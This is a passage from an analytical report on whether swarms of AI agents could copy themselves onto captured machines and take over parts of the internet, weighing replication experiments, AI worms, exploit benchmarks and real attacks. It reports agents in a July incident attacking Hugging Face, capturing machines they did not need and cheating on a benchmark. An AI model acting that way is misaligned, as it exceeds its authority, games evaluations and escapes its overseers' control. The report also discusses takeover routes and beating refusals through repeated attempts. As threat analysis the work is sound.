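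A low rate of cheating would not prove safety either. If one run in a thousand went wrong among 10,000 agents, that would be ten agents, and in July a single agent started a message board that about 1,200 came to use. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, nearly all the established agents joined in. So how the average agent behaves alone may matter less than what the others do after one finds a way in. Testing agents one at a time cannot measure that. A more informative test would let many agents work together for days, give them a chance to take machines they did not need, and record whether they kept any after the task ended.

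## Whether AI models can copy themselves and run on captured machines

As far as is publicly known, the models behind the July attack all ran on computing power that OpenAI could switch off. A swarm that no provider could stop would have to run elsewhere, and whether it could do so depends largely on the size of its model.

Engineers measure that size in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. A running model normally needs all of them in memory at once. At one byte per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 9 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up about 1,000. These figures are rough because engineers can compress a model to half a byte per parameter, which usually makes it a little worse, and because a running model needs extra memory for the text it is working on. The table assumes data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, like those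 Air and colleagues used.

| Parameters | Memory at one byte each | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 GB | A cheap single-board computer |
| 9 billion | 9 GB | A good laptop or gaming PC |
| 26 billion | 26 GB | A top-end desktop graphics card |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | Two data-centre processors |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | At least 13 data-centre processors |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 GB | At least 63 data-centre processors |

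The table includes the last row because some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to the Fortune story *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). The cameras, routers and TV boxes in an ordinary botnet belong in the first row at best.

A model that fits on such a device can't do much. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes putting a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap board, with 4 gigabytes of memory, that already ran part of his house. Compressed to 768 megabytes, the model wrote faster than he could read and didn't disrupt the board's normal job. The 4-billion-parameter version would not fit in the board's spare memory. The smaller model passed six of his eight checks. But when he gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control and asked for a garage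 light that was not on the list, it tried to switch the light on. The light did not exist, and he had not connected the model to anything. This was one evening's test of one model, but a model that makes this mistake is very far from being able to plan a break-in.

### Where a swarm could run, and who could switch it off

The easiest place for an AI model to run copies of itself is on its developer's own servers, because the model is already there and the hardware is good enough. But the developer can stop everything that runs on them. Nolan points out that the largest models have to run in data centres, which makes it easier for their developers to monitor them and shut them down. This worked in July, but more than a week late.

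Agents could also use cloud computers, either by renting them or by breaking into an account that someone else pays for, as they did at Modal in July. The cloud company can cut the agents off, and so can the customer whose account they are using. The model's developer can help only if the agents are sending requests to a model that it hosts, not if they are running an open-weight model themselves. The cloud would give a swarm powerful hardware outside the developer's control, but cloud companies charge by the hour and would notice unpaid bills. A swarm with accounts at many companies would take longer to remove, particularly if some were in countries that ignored requests from abroad, which was John Thickstun's worry about Russia.

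Captured devices belong to many different people, and each owner controls only their own. The owner of an infected TV box can unplug it, but most owners would never know that they should. Internet providers are better placed to act, because a spreading model would have to send very large files between devices that do not normally exchange data. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that providers could detect this traffic and quarantine the infected customers. People could therefore fight such a swarm, but thousands of organisations would have to act, whereas in July one company was enough.

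Some agents can spread without taking a model with them. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, considers agents built with programs such as OpenClaw. According to the post, small text files of around 50 kilobytes define such an agent, which makes it easy to copy. But every copy still needs a model, and if all the copies send their requests to one company's model, that company can stop them all. This makes such agents fairly easy to stop. An agent that carries its own weights is harder to stop, but it is also harder to spread.

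### Experiments before the summer of 2026

Studies define self-replication differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a strict definition, which requires the agent to put a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its weights, its program code and the software it runs on. Several of the best-known results don't meet this definition because the model installed a different model.

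In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench to test separately the abilities a model would need to copy itself. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four abilities: obtaining resources, taking model weights from where they are stored, setting up copies on new computers, and staying on those computers for a long time. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 families. The models had particular trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

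Results on separate stages can make the whole task look easier than it is. If a model succeeded 80% of the time at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 41% of the time. Even so, Air and colleagues cite later figures from the AI Security Institute in which models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Models have tried to copy themselves in other controlled tests, but usually because something specific in the situation prompted them. The institute wanted to detect these abilities early because the harm might be especially hard to reverse, though it thought the harm could also be as minor as that of a very persistent spam bot.

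Pan, Dai and colleagues had also reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves, including some with only 14 billion parameters. Their agents copied files and started programs on a machine they were already allowed to use, so they did not have to break into anything. A system administrator does roughly the same thing when setting up a second copy of a program.

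In May 2026, Air and colleagues added a break-in to the test. Their agents had to get into another server, transfer everything a model needs and start a working copy. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on one data-centre processor, copied itself in 33% of attempts. The developers of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 keep the weights private, so the researchers asked those models to install a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 81%.

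The 81% result shows that Opus 4.6 could spread somebody else's model, not that it could copy itself. That ability would matter a great deal to a criminal, but it would not get Claude out of Anthropic's control. Live in the Future, a commentary site, misreads the figure as proof that Anthropic's own model could self-replicate four times out of five. The site is more careful about the test conditions. The researchers told the agents to replicate, chose targets with flaws that a competent administrator would have fixed, supplied those targets with suitable processors, and let the agents run commands without anyone reviewing them. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, also doubted that the environments were realistic.

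Other experts said the size of the models makes them hard to copy. Replicating a full language model is "not like copying a small worm across a network", Watkins said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic, and Watkins thought that nothing as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could feasibly replicate itself. Upload times support this view for large models. At 20 megabits a second, a decent upload speed for a home, a trillion-parameter model would take more than four and a half days to send, while a 9-billion-parameter model would take an hour.

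### A worm that chose its own attacks

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how far a smaller model could get on a varied network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, they built a worm around an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Unlike an ordinary worm, it examined each machine it reached, worked out what to try, and revised its plan when an attempt failed.

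The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network that imitated a company's. The network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. (The paper also says that the worm broke into 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%.) The longest chain of copies reached a seventh generation. The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended.

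Guan and colleagues showed a worm breaking into machines and spreading, and they separately showed it installing its own model, but they did not show one continuous run in which it broke into a machine and then ran its model on that machine's processor. In the main experiment's seven-day runs, most of the machines stood in for ordinary office equipment, and the ones that were supposed to have graphics processors (GPUs) did not have them. In a separate test on real GPUs, the worm got its model running 68.8% of the time, but it started with access to the machines. Their statement that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical" goes a little further than these results. Zhou and Freeman later described the work as showing that agents could copy model weights across a GPU cluster, which overstates the main experiment.

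The researchers also simplified the test by planting common weaknesses on the machines, as Air and colleagues had. But they deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. Real defenders would probably find it easy to spot, but they could not count on that with a worm built by a criminal.

The way the worm divided its work may be the most important result for Amodei's warning. Only machines with a good processor were meant to run the model. Smaller devices carried a light program and got their instructions from those machines. No single machine is essential in this design, because each captured machine that runs the model can direct its own part of the network.

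Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a model of this size is weak when it works alone. It repeats attacks that have already failed, forgets passwords it found earlier, writes faulty code, and loses track of which connection leads to which machine. They think it mainly lacks knowledge rather than judgement, and that a well-designed program around the model can supply much of what is missing. Their results support this, but people designed that program carefully, and a misaligned agent would have to obtain something similar or write its own.

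### Anthropic's experiments on cheap devices

All of these experiments assumed that the swarm would find some powerful processors. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether it could do without them. They ran several separate experiments, and most of the argument since has been about what their results show together.

Programmers often have trouble setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine, because software that works on one kind of hardware often fails on another. Ordinary malware can handle only the differences its makers planned for. In Anthropic's test, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, which included a hobbyist's board and desktop computers. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, it was installing a different company's model with 8 billion parameters, so this was not strictly self-replication. But the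 two models are so close in size that the first could probably have installed itself on most of the same machines.

Small models also got better at the installation task when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A swarm could therefore get better at spreading without any change to its weights, much as the agents in July learned from one another's messages.

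In another experiment, the researchers bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. The researchers divided and installed the model themselves, so the experiment shows only that such hardware can run such a model.

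The test that came closest to a worm used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers put a worm on one, with instructions to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, the large Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to analyse the July attack, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in order. Zhou and Freeman write that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also complete the sequence.

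This test was easier than a real attack in two ways. First, the devices let the worm in without a login, so it did not have to break into them, which is why the researchers call the result an upper bound. Second, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) points out that GLM-5.2 directed everything from a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. Instead of copying itself, it spread an 8-billion-parameter model that could not have done GLM-5.2's job.

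A small model can install a model on many kinds of hardware, and cheap devices can jointly run a medium-sized one, but the only open-weight model that spread from device to device was too large to run on the devices it spread to. Saxton quotes Anthropic's researchers as acknowledging, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They roughly estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level on this test by the end of 2026 if past progress continues. They also expect such a replicator to spread slowly, taking a day or more to make each copy and days to double in number.

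### How critics and supporters reacted

In the Reuters story that Geo News carried, Ciaran Martin called the work interesting but saw no crisis in cheap televisions being able to run a small model. He is right about the TV boxes, which show that weak hardware can run a model very slowly, because that was never the hardest part of a takeover. His remark is a weaker answer to the installation test, in which a small model did something that ordinary malware cannot. His suspicion of "vendor exaggeration" is a reason to read Anthropic's headline sceptically, but most critics have relied on limitations that Anthropic itself published.

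The computer scientist Zhengxiong Li took the same results more seriously. Geo News also reports his concern that a worm could improvise its way onto new devices, and that a system spread over many devices with no central service might be hard to contain. Anthropic's tests support the second concern better than the first. They covered improvised installation but not improvised hijacking. Guan and colleagues provide better evidence for hijacking. Their worm had to find its own way into each machine, though every machine had weaknesses that the researchers had planted.

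Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the post almost entirely. He wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered them to succeed. The first two objections are largely correct about the eight-device test. The objection about agency is weaker. Kurtzer notes that the researchers' software launched the worm with instructions to spread, but this is how researchers test an ability, and a criminal would give the same instructions. The objection does apply to any claim that a model would choose to spread by itself, which none of the replication experiments has shown. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more moderate and, according to The Dispute Index, called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

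Much of this disagreement is about what "may" means in Anthropic's title. The critics have used Anthropic's own data to refute the claim that AI models can already spread across household devices. But the title can also be read as claiming that the remaining obstacles seem to be ones that somewhat better small models could overcome. The experiments are decent evidence for that claim, and none of the critics has offered evidence against it.

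### Whether models are too large to spread

The largest models are still too large to spread this way. OpenAI has not published the size of the models that attacked Hugging Face, but they belong to the class that runs in data centres. At Anthropic's ratio of 15 TV boxes to 26 billion parameters, one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model would need nearly 3,000 boxes working at once. It would be too slow to be useful even if every box stayed online. The agents would also have to steal the weights first. Thickstun's objection therefore holds for the models that have done the most alarming things.

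The argument that AI models are too large to spread does not hold for small models. A file of a few gigabytes is no harder to move than a long film, and a laptop or gaming PC can run a model of that size at a useful speed. Air and colleagues, Guan and colleagues, and Zhou and Freeman all got models that fit on a single processor to do substantial parts of the work needed to spread. Anyone who still argues from size has to specify the size and explain why a model small enough to spread would be too weak or too slow to do much damage.

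There is a good argument that it would be both on the cheapest devices. At 0.39 tokens a second, a group of 15 TV boxes would need about a month to write a million tokens. Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, although much of that was text the agents read, and reading is faster than writing. An agent that slow could not keep up with defenders who change a password or fix a flaw in an afternoon.

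Capturing a large number of devices would help less than one might expect. Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes, infected more than two million devices. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, as 华尔街见闻 reports. Anthropic's researchers put the botnet's total computing power at about 40 H100s, a common data-centre processor. Renting that much would cost less than $4,000 a day at the hourly prices that Air and colleagues give for similar hardware, so a criminal group with money would have little reason to capture two million TV boxes for their processing power. No cloud company could cut off access to captured devices, but perhaps only a misaligned swarm, or a gang that had already lost its cloud accounts, would care enough about that to accept such slow machines.

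A mixed swarm is more plausible than one made only of household gadgets. It would run a capable open-weight model on a limited number of powerful captured machines, which would direct many more weak ones, as in the design that Guan and colleagues tested. Zhou and Freeman also suggest that a small replicator might seek out data-centre processors once it had spread. A mixed swarm could be as skilled as the best open-weight models, but it would bring back Rob T. Lee's leash in a looser form. Powerful processors are expensive and usually busy, so their owners have good reason to notice when something else is using them, while most of the machines that nobody watches are too weak to run a good model.

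The swarm would have to keep capturing strong machines at least as fast as their owners took them back. None of the replication experiments measured whether AI agents could do this. Guan and colleagues came closest, with a worm that spread for a week, but only through a network built for the experiment. The eight-device test is even less informative, because the worm did not have to break in. If a small model matched GLM-5.2 on that test by the end of the year, that would show only that it could install a model and pass it on, which is much less than OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

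## Whether agents can break into enough systems before defenders respond

To capture machines faster than their owners take them back, a swarm would have to do four things: find flaws in software or in how people have set it up, turn those flaws into working attacks, use the attacks on a great many machines, and keep its access after the owners respond. Researchers can study flaws and attacks safely on a copy of a program, but to test whether an intruder can keep its access, they need people trying to remove it. Hardly anyone has run that test with AI, so the public evidence is strong on finding flaws and gets weaker with each later step.

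Agents can break into some systems without exploiting a software flaw. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face partly with leaked credentials. Alexander Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (The Record, 2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by similarly basic means. The defences against these methods are old and cheap, which is fairly good news for careful organisations, though careless ones remain exposed.

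### Finding flaws

Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, much the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

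Some of the new flaws are in the kinds of internet-connected devices that make up ordinary botnets. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (2026) treats these flaws as a sign that AI is growing more powerful and that critical infrastructure is still weak.

Attackers and defenders both look for flaws, and whoever finds one first has the advantage. A single model can now do more after someone points it at a target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents in the July attack, solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than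 on medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for AI.

### Turning a flaw into a working attack

Most flaws are harmless until someone works out how to use them, which can take an expert weeks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, measures only this step. Its 898 tasks use real flaws in ordinary programs, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and in the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent was given a description of a flaw and an input that set it off, then had two hours to gain powers on the target machine that it should not have had. People found the flaws and chose the targets, and the agents did the rest alone.

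With the usual protections in modern software switched off, the best model in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120. Wang and colleagues then switched the protections on and reran the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45, or 5% of all the tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 21, or 2%. These lower numbers are more relevant to the internet because most up-to-date systems have the protections.

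The test made the models look weaker than they were in several ways. Each model had one attempt per task, some tasks were probably impossible, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the researchers allowed it six hours. GPT-5.5's attempts were also cheap, at about $35 per task including failures, or roughly $260 for each working attack.

These appear to be the newest detailed scores, but they are already out of date. By the time OpenAI reviewed the July attack, its models had collectively produced the right answer at least once for about 700 of the 898 tasks. An unknown number of those answers came from cheating, so 700 is an upper limit on how many tasks the models solved legitimately.

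### Capturing a simulated network

A working attack on one program is only one step towards taking over a company's network. The UK's AI Security Institute tests longer chains of steps by giving a model a simulated company network and a general goal to pursue without human help. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulations, The Last Ones, which had weak defences and a way in that the institute had planted.

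On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. According to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security experts had reviewed the network's design and nobody had planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the detailed results, which the table shows beside the earlier ones.

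| Test | Model | Successes | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 157 of 898 | Standard protections off, no defenders |
| ExploitGym, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 45 of those 157 | Standard protections on, no defenders |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Weak, with a planted way in, no defenders |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated controls, no defenders |
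| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Automated controls, no defenders |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated controls, no defenders |

The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Both Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it, partly through what the institute called "original and experimental security research". They formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its earlier simulations.

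The fall in cost may matter more than the perfect score. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about $168, while MalwareTech put each of Mythos Preview's successes on The Last Ones, an easier network, at $8,000 or more. The accounting behind the two figures may differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 times. MalwareTech's argument that human hackers are cheaper was reasonable in September but no longer holds.

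The result is still weak evidence on whether a swarm could take a real company's network and hold it. No security team was watching Zero Energy, so the institute learned nothing about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage. It had also accidentally given them extra access to internal systems at the start, so in effect they began with a foothold that a real attacker would have had to gain. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. However, the institute regards the result as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

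Tests of single agents may underestimate what many agents can do together. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy alone, but in July, agents running on it were part of a group that gained administrator access at a real company. The comparison is loose because most of the group's agents ran on another model, and the group had internet access and leaked credentials.

The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards that OpenAI put on the public version, and warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not apply to that version. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If ten attempts were independent, which they would not quite be, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Refusals also do not protect against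 unreleased agents that run without these safeguards.

### What hackers have done with agents

In September 2026, Anthropic and Google published cases of hackers using swarms of agents. People chose the purpose of these attacks, so none of the cases is an example of agents choosing to attack on their own. Sabin's summary is less clear about how much the hackers left to the agents after that, because it treats all the cases together.

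In early 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, discovered a Chinese-speaking criminal group that used AI in nearly every part of its work, from scouting web servers to keeping access to them. AI wrote plans and scripts and worked out why things had failed, while people ran the operation. Talos thinks this lets such groups attack more targets with less expertise. The case is one of the few pieces of real-world evidence about using AI to keep access, but the AI was helping people. It would be harder for an agent to keep access alone while defenders tried to remove it.

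The expected flood of attacks had not come by September, when Martin reported on the imbalance between attackers and defenders. Software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The position was similar on 3 November, when Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), launched its annual report. Horne said the risk comes from old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on an enormous scale, not from new kinds of attack (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

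Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had been attacked with agent programs originally written to test defences. The attackers ran them on cheap open models or on access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses was new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing they could not already get, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

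This fits Sabin's conclusion that AI is speeding up familiar tactics. Many organisations with old weaknesses have survived only because nobody had got round to attacking them, so that conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds. If attacking each target takes little effort, obscurity will no longer protect them.

### The worm that researchers built for WeChat

The clearest public example of AI helping to build software that spreads itself is Calif's WeChat worm, which The New York Times reported on 8 September. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) says that the company's researchers, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote a first working attack in about two days, and that building the worm took another week. Calif thinks the work would once have taken a larger team months.

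According to Calif, AI did most of the work and people supplied "the judgment about what to target and how to test it safely". People decided that WeChat was worth attacking, recognised when they had something serious, and stopped after demonstrating the attack on three phones. A misaligned swarm would have to make such choices itself, though OpenAI's agents did choose a target themselves in July.

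Calif estimates that an attacker could have used the flaw to compromise more than a billion phones or accounts. Nobody tested that, and the worm would have spread less smoothly in practice, because it could reach people only from the account of someone on their contact list. But the same worm worked on both iPhones and Android phones because they ran the same app, even though their operating systems have little in common.

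Calif told Tencent, which owns WeChat, about the flaw in July, and ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Tencent fixed it. The public heard about the worm only after the fix. When a single company controls an app, it can protect nearly all users almost at once if a friendly researcher finds the flaw first.

### How fast defenders can fix things

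Large software companies have responded to the surge by fixing far more flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to Horne.

Elsewhere, fixes have fallen well behind discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means only about 4% were marked as fixed. Some of the others may have been too recent or too minor to have been fixed, or may have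 been fixed without anyone updating the ledger. But volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone depends on, and AI can send them reports much faster than they can read them.

A fix also protects a system only after somebody installs it. Publishing a fix can increase the risk to people who are slow to install it, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. The worm that Guan and colleagues built used published notices in this way.

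Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for some time, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the machine it is attacking, but a hospital that let an agent change its systems without supervision might have to cancel operations if the agent made a mistake.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

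An estimated 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP, so a serious flaw in it is about as close as the internet comes to a single weakness that would let attackers into most of it. The events of October 2026 are therefore the best recent test of what happens when such a flaw appears. Security researchers found two in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and attackers could use them to run commands on a server without logging in.

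Word of the PHP2Shell flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October, four days before PHP's developers released the fixes. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026), published the day the fixes came out, reported that code demonstrating the flaws was already appearing. Widespread attempts began soon afterwards. Attackers therefore had a head start and a huge number of targets, and they knew that both would shrink quickly.

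Defenders treated PHP2Shell as an emergency. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026), and banks in Japan went offline. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the fixes.

A day after the fixes came out, Cloudflare, a company that protects many of the world's websites, had counted millions of attempted attacks, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed, according to Constantin (2026), *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity office.

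But by 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass exploitation. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, reached the same conclusion a day later, but noted that nobody knew how many attacks had worked. There still seem to have been no reports of mass exploitation by early December. It may yet happen or be discovered, because quiet intrusions can take months to detect and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, described a further flaw that would not get an emergency fix.

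The speed of the response cannot be the whole explanation, because many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and their owners are the least likely to have acted within days. If the attack had been easy, attackers should have broken into many of those servers. The BSI's remark suggests that the attack was hard to carry out, perhaps because attackers had to adapt it to each server's setup.

This supports Numa Dhamani's argument from variety. She was talking about the many different technologies on the internet, but here even the variety within one technology seems to have been enough to slow attackers down. Variety may offer less protection in the future, because AI agents are getting better at working out how to make a complicated attack succeed on an unfamiliar system.

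The case also shows that an attack can cause disruption even if it barely succeeds. Banks and news sites cut people off as a precaution, before anyone had confirmed a break-in. They could keep this up for a few days, but if flaws of this size came out every week, defenders would have to choose between constant interruptions and running systems they knew to be unsafe.

PHP's good luck may not hold for other shared software. In late April 2026 a critical flaw became public in cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies and website owners use to manage sites. The Hacker News (2026) reported that numerous groups soon exploited it to install ransomware, mine cryptocurrency, leave themselves a way back in and add machines to botnets. Researchers were tracking more than 2,000 internet addresses involved in automated attacks. Fewer websites were at risk than with PHP, but the attackers did far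 more damage because the flaw was easier to exploit.

### Variety against shared software

Both sides of the argument about variety can cite these cases. No single attack works on every system, but a flaw in widely used software, such as PHP or WeChat, can expose an enormous number of machines or accounts.

Whether a shared layer helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on who can install the fix. Tencent could update WeChat for nearly everyone, but each hosting company or site owner has to update PHP separately, and Alspach notes that their speed may depend a lot on their size. Many connected devices never receive a fix. Such central control would also be valuable to an intruder, which is why Rahul Madduluri worries about a few widely used suppliers. These suppliers are usually better defended than their customers, but no test of AI so far has measured how well agents do against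 a large supplier with a security team on duty.

Hospitals, schools and water companies, by contrast, are slow to patch, as Ortutay described, and many run old equipment that they cannot easily take offline. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A swarm could easily break into organisations like these, and they would be slow to recover. If enough of them failed together, the disruption would be widespread and people could die. Breaking into them would do less to give a swarm control of the internet, because the internet does not run through their servers and few of them have the powerful processors that a swarm would need to run its own models.

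### What adaptable agents change

The variety of systems on the internet has protected it from ordinary worms, partly because each kind of system needed its own attack. For most of the internet's history, developing each attack took weeks or months of expert work, so attackers chose one or two very common systems and ignored the rest.

Agents that can devise their own attacks weaken this protection considerably, because they can try something else when one flaw is fixed. In ExploitGym, agents often got in through a different flaw from the one the researchers had given them, including in 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 break-ins and 69 of Mythos Preview's 226. Sometimes an agent decided that the original flaw was useless and looked for another. Zero Energy had no intended way in, but the Astra models found one in every completed run. The worm that Guan and colleagues built also got through most of a varied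 network. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes that worm as a preview of malware that makes decisions human hackers used to make, though some of the experts Page consulted saw no reason to panic.

If breaking into each new kind of system takes an attacker a few hours and a few hundred dollars, variety makes a takeover slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At that speed, a thousand agents working separately could capture at most about 4,500 company networks a day, even if every attempt succeeded and nobody fought back. A month of this would be a disaster for about 135,000 companies, but it would leave most of the internet untouched and give defenders a month to respond to an attack that nobody could miss. The agents could go faster by reusing attacks on similar systems or going through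 shared suppliers, but they would then depend on common weaknesses again, and one fix could shut them out of many places at once.

For now, providers can switch off most of the agents that are best at adapting. GLM-5.1, the open-weight model in Wang and colleagues' test, solved 4 of the 898 tasks, and none once the researchers turned the protections on. Newer open-weight models are better, and the NCSC already calls some of those that criminals use "capable". But a swarm that switched to open-weight models to avoid being shut down would probably lose some of its ability to break into new systems.

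Adaptability helps agents least with keeping access. An agent that can find a second way in can come back after defenders close the first, and each return would take up the defenders' time. But defenders know their own network, can unplug machines, and can call in the police, software suppliers and AI models of their own. Every new attempt also gives them another chance to notice the intruder. OpenAI's agents stayed out after Hugging Face locked them out in July, although the most active ones had already stopped by then. Nobody has yet published a test in which agents like the Astra models try to keep access to a network for weeks against defenders who know they are there.

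## How far worms and botnets have spread, and what stopped them

No one has tested whether a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. The closest substitute is the record of self-spreading programs, which defenders have been removing from the internet since 1988. None of these programs could plan a break-in as an AI agent can, but each faced two obstacles that a swarm would also face. Only some machines were vulnerable to it, and people worked to remove it from the machines it infected.

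### How much of the internet one program has held

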